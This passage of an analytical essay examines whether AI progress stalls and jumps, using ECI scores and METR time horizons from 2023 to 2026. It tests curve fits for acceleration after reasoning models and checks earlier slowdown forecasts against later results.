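All of this history is biased toward stalls that ended in jumps, and the bias is hard to correct. To learn how often stalls end in jumps, a researcher would have to start with a list of stalls and check how each one turned out. AI Impacts instead started with suspected jumps and looked at what came before. If, for example, 10 of 100 stalled technologies recovered with a jump, 30 recovered gradually and 60 never recovered, a search for famous jumps would find the 10 and miss most of the other 90. Stalls would then seem to end in jumps far more often than they do. AI Impacts' later search for overhangs did start with pauses in progress, but it left out those with technical causes.

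People like to tell the story of neural networks because experts dismissed them and they succeeded anyway. Experts in the 1980s also dismissed methods that never worked, but hardly anyone writes about those. A history of AI that traces only the method that eventually succeeded will always show its years of neglect ending in success.

Cyc is one of the few well-known projects whose stall has not ended in a jump. Doug Lenat began it in the 1980s to give computers common sense by writing down everyday knowledge as rules. He estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the system would know enough to learn the rest by reading. A private company still develops Cyc, which now has about 30 million rules, but it has never reached that point. After forty years, it is still hard to tell whether Cyc is one discovery away from working or a dead end.

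## What measurements from 2023 to 2026 show

Measurements of AI's ability are much better since 2023 than during the AI winters. They cover the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024, the best recent test of how a new method affects progress.

The table lists models that held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) when they came out. The scores come from Epoch AI, except the last, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*.

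| Date | Leading model | ECI |
|---|---|---:|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini, a reasoning model | 136.6 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

Epoch AI draws separate straight lines through the leading non-reasoning models and the leading reasoning models. The non-reasoning line rises by about 6 points a year and the reasoning line by about 14.

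### Three readings of 2024

These scores can look like a stall followed by a jump. The top score rose by 1.4 points in the thirteen months after GPT-4, then by 15 points in the next eight. On release, o1-mini scored 6.6 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a gain that would have taken five years at the pace of those first thirteen months.

The flat period is a poor baseline, though, because GPT-4 was unusually good for its time. It led the index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, while the median lead since then has been about seven weeks. GPT-4 started about 3 points above the trend line for non-reasoning models, and by April 2024 the top score was about 2 points below that line. GPT-4's head start therefore accounts for more than half of the apparent slowdown, and the rest equals about four months of normal progress.

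Even those four months may be noise, because GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If its true score was near the bottom of that range, the top score rose at the normal rate throughout. Other developers were also improving quickly. Meta's best score rose from 109.7 in February 2023 to 122.6 in April 2024. Catching up is easier than leading, but Meta's gains show that existing methods were still producing better models.

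METR's time horizon can't show whether progress stalled. It was also nearly flat, at about 5 minutes for GPT-4 and 7 minutes for the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, but the essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the measure is too noisy to show trends over short periods. It doesn't even clearly separate GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was obviously more capable.

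The third reading is that progress became faster after the shift to reasoning models. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, equal to about nine months of progress at the earlier rate. Extended to mid-November 2026, the two lines are about 21 points apart. The reasoning line's steeper slope accounts for more than three quarters of that gap, and the initial step accounts for the rest.

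Non-reasoning models were still improving when reasoning models arrived. GPT-4.5, released five months after the reasoning model o1-mini, scored 2 points above the trend line for non-reasoning models.

### A test of eight curves

A more careful comparison appears in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. It uses four measures of progress:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
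- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, which allowed both a sudden step and a change of slope. A third was a line that could bend, with whether and where it bent estimated from the data. The other five accelerated smoothly, ranging from a line with a slight upward curve to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

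A flexible curve can always fit past data closely, so the researchers tested how well each curve predicted data it had not seen. For the ECI, they fitted each curve to the scores up to June 2024 and measured its errors on later models, then repeated this after adding one observation at a time. Before comparing the curves, they chose the average error over the next six months as the main criterion. They also prepared the data in four ways, for example by using only each lab's main releases, and checked whether leaving out a few observations changed the curves' ranking.

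The two separate lines predicted best on three of the four measures. They showed a one-time rise when reasoning models appeared, followed by progress about two to three times as fast as before. Several of the smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study can't establish an exact rate or rule out gradual acceleration with no distinct break.

Progress on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, unlike in the work that labs have recently trained them to do. It also notes that only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect.

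The three measures that accelerated cover mostly programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check many answers. The results are therefore good evidence that the new method sped up progress on checkable tasks, but weaker evidence about other tasks. When the researchers decided to separate reasoning models from the others, they already knew that scores had risen in 2024. Testing on unseen data doesn't fully correct for that hindsight.

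### Whether the acceleration began before o1

In an earlier analysis of data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best-fitting break in the ECI came on 8 April 2024, when progress sped up from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. That was five months before the first reasoning models, and the 90% interval for the date ended on 19 August 2024, also before o1. If progress sped up before reasoning models came out, they can't have been the only cause.

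That analysis put the break in April partly because it required the two lines to meet at the break, so it could show a change in slope but not a sudden jump. If progress jumped in September and then continued at a steeper slope, a fit with no jump would have to start the steeper line earlier. The two lines in the newer analysis, extended backward, cross in early February 2024. An April break is therefore compatible with a change in September.

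But the objection still has some force, because non-reasoning models also sped up. Their top score rose by 10 points from April 2024 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, or about 11 points a year. Part of this was probably a recovery from the flat period. The labels "reasoning" and "non-reasoning" are also imprecise. Epoch AI notes that labs began to rely more on reinforcement learning, and to use more computing power per answer, around when models began to write out their reasoning. Some benefits of the new method may have reached non-reasoning models first.

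The best-fitting breakpoint for the time horizon came later, in October 2024, when its growth sped up by 40%. One measure's breakpoint falls before o1 and the other's after it, so the safest conclusion is that progress accelerated sometime in 2024 and that reasoning models were a large part of the reason.

### Scales without a natural unit

All of these comparisons assume that a point represents the same difference in capability anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI has this property. Benchmark results can rank models, but the size of the gaps between them depends on the S-shaped curve that the ECI assumes for every benchmark. If each benchmark had its own curve, the same results could give the same ranking with different gaps. IQ has the same problem, since nobody can check whether the difference between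 85 and 100 equals that between 130 and 145.

The essay also suggests how the 2024 acceleration might be an artifact. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, and they separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. An index that includes more of these tests would exaggerate the progress of models trained for such problems. METR's task set may have a similar flaw, because it combines a group of very short tasks with a group of longer ones, and the acceleration began at about the point where models moved from one group to the other. Progress on WeirdML, which isn't split this way, didn't accelerate.

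*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) is a statistical reanalysis that used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to check how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time it takes a person. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The time horizons of leading models rose within that easier range, from about 5 minutes to 30, between GPT-4 and the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024. If Fithian is right, the time-horizon chart exaggerates progress before reasoning models took over, and progress accelerated more than the chart shows.

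The ECI's interval for o1 (140.9 to 143.7) lies entirely above its interval for GPT-4.5 (134.9 to 139.4), so the new method had already overtaken the largest OpenAI model of the older kind. This conclusion depends only on the order of the models, not on how much capability a point represents. Whether the new method produced a one-time jump or a faster rate of improvement is less certain, because that depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

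### Time horizons up to November 2026

After reasoning models appeared, labs used much more reinforcement learning, which could have caused a second jump. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, described reasonably strong arguments that the time horizon might reach 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached a little over 2 hours. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. He concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps.

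Forecasts then turned out too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, up from about 5 for a model released two and a half months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her January forecasts for software much too conservative. But models had nearly exhausted the task set, and the 95% interval for the Opus 4.6 estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

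*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports that METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at programming. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

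METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimates of their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every recalculation, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possibility that remains untested.

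AI progress looks much less steep when measured by real work inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from ECI scores with the companies' internal figures. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon still grew from June to October, but much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

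### Claude Mythos Preview and the rest of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which seemed to break the trend. It scored 159.2 on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, according to Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15.5 points a year. With Mythos Preview included, Anthropic calculated a recent rate of 28.8 points a year if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, or 67.4 if it began with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The higher rate would mean that the models gained more in two months than they would have in eight at the earlier pace.

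Later models made Mythos Preview look more like an outlier. Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the announcement and scored close to the earlier trend. In June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview. It scored 162.5 on the public ECI, half a point above the trend line for reasoning models. In early April, that score would have been about two and a half months ahead of the line.

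Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to research by its staff, without significant help from AI, but it kept the details secret, so nobody outside the company and its reviewers can say how much of the gain came from a new method. Greenblatt speculated that Anthropic had enlarged or improved pretraining, and that training Mythos Preview took about 10^27 operations. That is fifty times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, but three years of growth at the usual fourfold annual rate would increase the total by at least that much.

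Opus 4.7 was back on trend, which slightly favors the explanation that Mythos Preview was just a larger model. A better method should eventually help smaller models too, though nine days was too short for Anthropic to transfer it. Either way, there is no public evidence that Mythos Preview introduced a new paradigm.

The top ECI score then rose by less than a point from late April to the end of August, while the trend implied a rise of about 5. Someone looking at the chart in August could have concluded that reasoning models had reached their limit. Then OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a new record in the fall, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on 9 November. The trend line extended to that date gives about 168, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174 for the next leading model, so Fable 5.2 was at the top of the range.

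That could be the start of another acceleration, which would fit the speedup METR found at Anthropic. But Bogaart and colleagues stress that Fable 5.2 is a single data point. Scores also change after a model's release. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra 166 points, and it had 169 by November. That three-point revision equals two and a half months of progress.

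Faster growth in hardware probably doesn't explain the higher rate since 2024. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity companies add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Labs may still have used a larger share of their hardware for reinforcement learning.

### Two forecasts of a slowdown

People who expected a slowdown also made predictions we can now check. In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), Thane Ruthenis predicted that no known method would lead to AGI. He expected models to keep improving, but in ways that had less and less to do with becoming generally smarter.

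His most specific prediction was that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. On the ECI, GPT-5 gained 12.4 points over GPT-4.5 in just over five months, slightly more than GPT-4.5 had gained over GPT-4 in two years. The prediction failed by this measure, although Ruthenis had said he would consider such benchmark gains meaningless. He was also thinking of models trained with far more compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used only about three times as much as GPT-4, so GPT-5 didn't test his view of what a huge increase in pretraining would do.

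Ruthenis was wrong about mathematics. He expected that longer chains of reasoning would not lead to "math being solved," and that reports of models making discoveries on their own would prove misleading or cherry-picked. AI systems have since solved famous open problems, including the Erdős problems mentioned earlier. He had written that if mathematics was solved, the rest of his predictions might be invalid. Mathematicians still have plenty to do, but those predictions now deserve less confidence.

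He also wrote that language models seemed as bad at staying on course through long tasks as they had been at the time of GPT-3.5. By METR's measure, the horizon has grown more than a thousandfold, from about 36 seconds for a version of GPT-3.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Ruthenis had already objected that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Naam's comparison supports that objection, but not the claim that models had made no progress.

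His prediction that reinforcement learning would not carry over to tasks without easily checked answers has held up better. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and in METR's November tests, models were weakest where they needed judgment. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard the organization sets for its employees. This shows a gap between kinds of tasks, but showing that models have stopped improving at this kind of work would require running the same test at several dates.

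The last part of the forecast can't be checked yet. Ruthenis expected someone to find a different approach to AI, probably in the 2030s, and thought it would by default kill everyone within a year. This clearly predicts a stall followed by a jump. One reader complained that Ruthenis would accept only AGI itself as proof that he was wrong. Another replied that the remaining tests are close to AGI, so people may not be able to tell that AGI is coming until the last moment.

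In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever told Patel that an age of research was beginning. In a later correction, he wrote that scaling up present methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing.

The first half of Sutskever's forecast was right. The top ECI score was 153.1 when Gemini 3 Pro came out that month, and it rose by 21 points over the following year, faster than the trend. The best evidence on the second half concerns learning from experience. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a new benchmark that tests whether models get better at a complex board game by playing it. The results suggested that they struggle to. This is close to the gap that Patel calls continual learning. But the forecast is compatible with almost any rise in benchmark scores, so we can't tell from those scores whether the missing ability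 matters.

### What continued progress leaves untested

The measurements are good evidence that AI didn't need another new paradigm to get from o1's level to the level of late 2026. They don't show what would happen if AI did need one, or how long it would take to find.

For example, suppose three people agree that present methods will stop working at an ECI score of 200. One expects a long stall, one expects a stall and then a jump, and one expects another method to take over at once. All three would have predicted the same scores up to 174, so the record so far doesn't favor any of them. It only counts against people who expected a lower limit.

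Many people count reasoning models as a new paradigm, but nobody knows whether AI depended on them to pass o1's score. Epoch AI classes every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so its line for non-reasoning models ends there. If that line had continued at the same slope, it would have reached o1's score in about April 2026, sixteen months after o1 did. Labs changed methods while the old one still worked, so the episode shows how a better method speeds up progress but provides little evidence about how long a field waits when its method has failed. For the same reason, Scott Alexander's prediction that labs would quickly find a replacement is untested.

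A direct test would need an ability that present methods hardly improve. Learning from experience may be one, if scores on the board game stay low while the ECI keeps rising. Researchers could then measure how long the scores stay low and whether a new method raises them gradually or suddenly.
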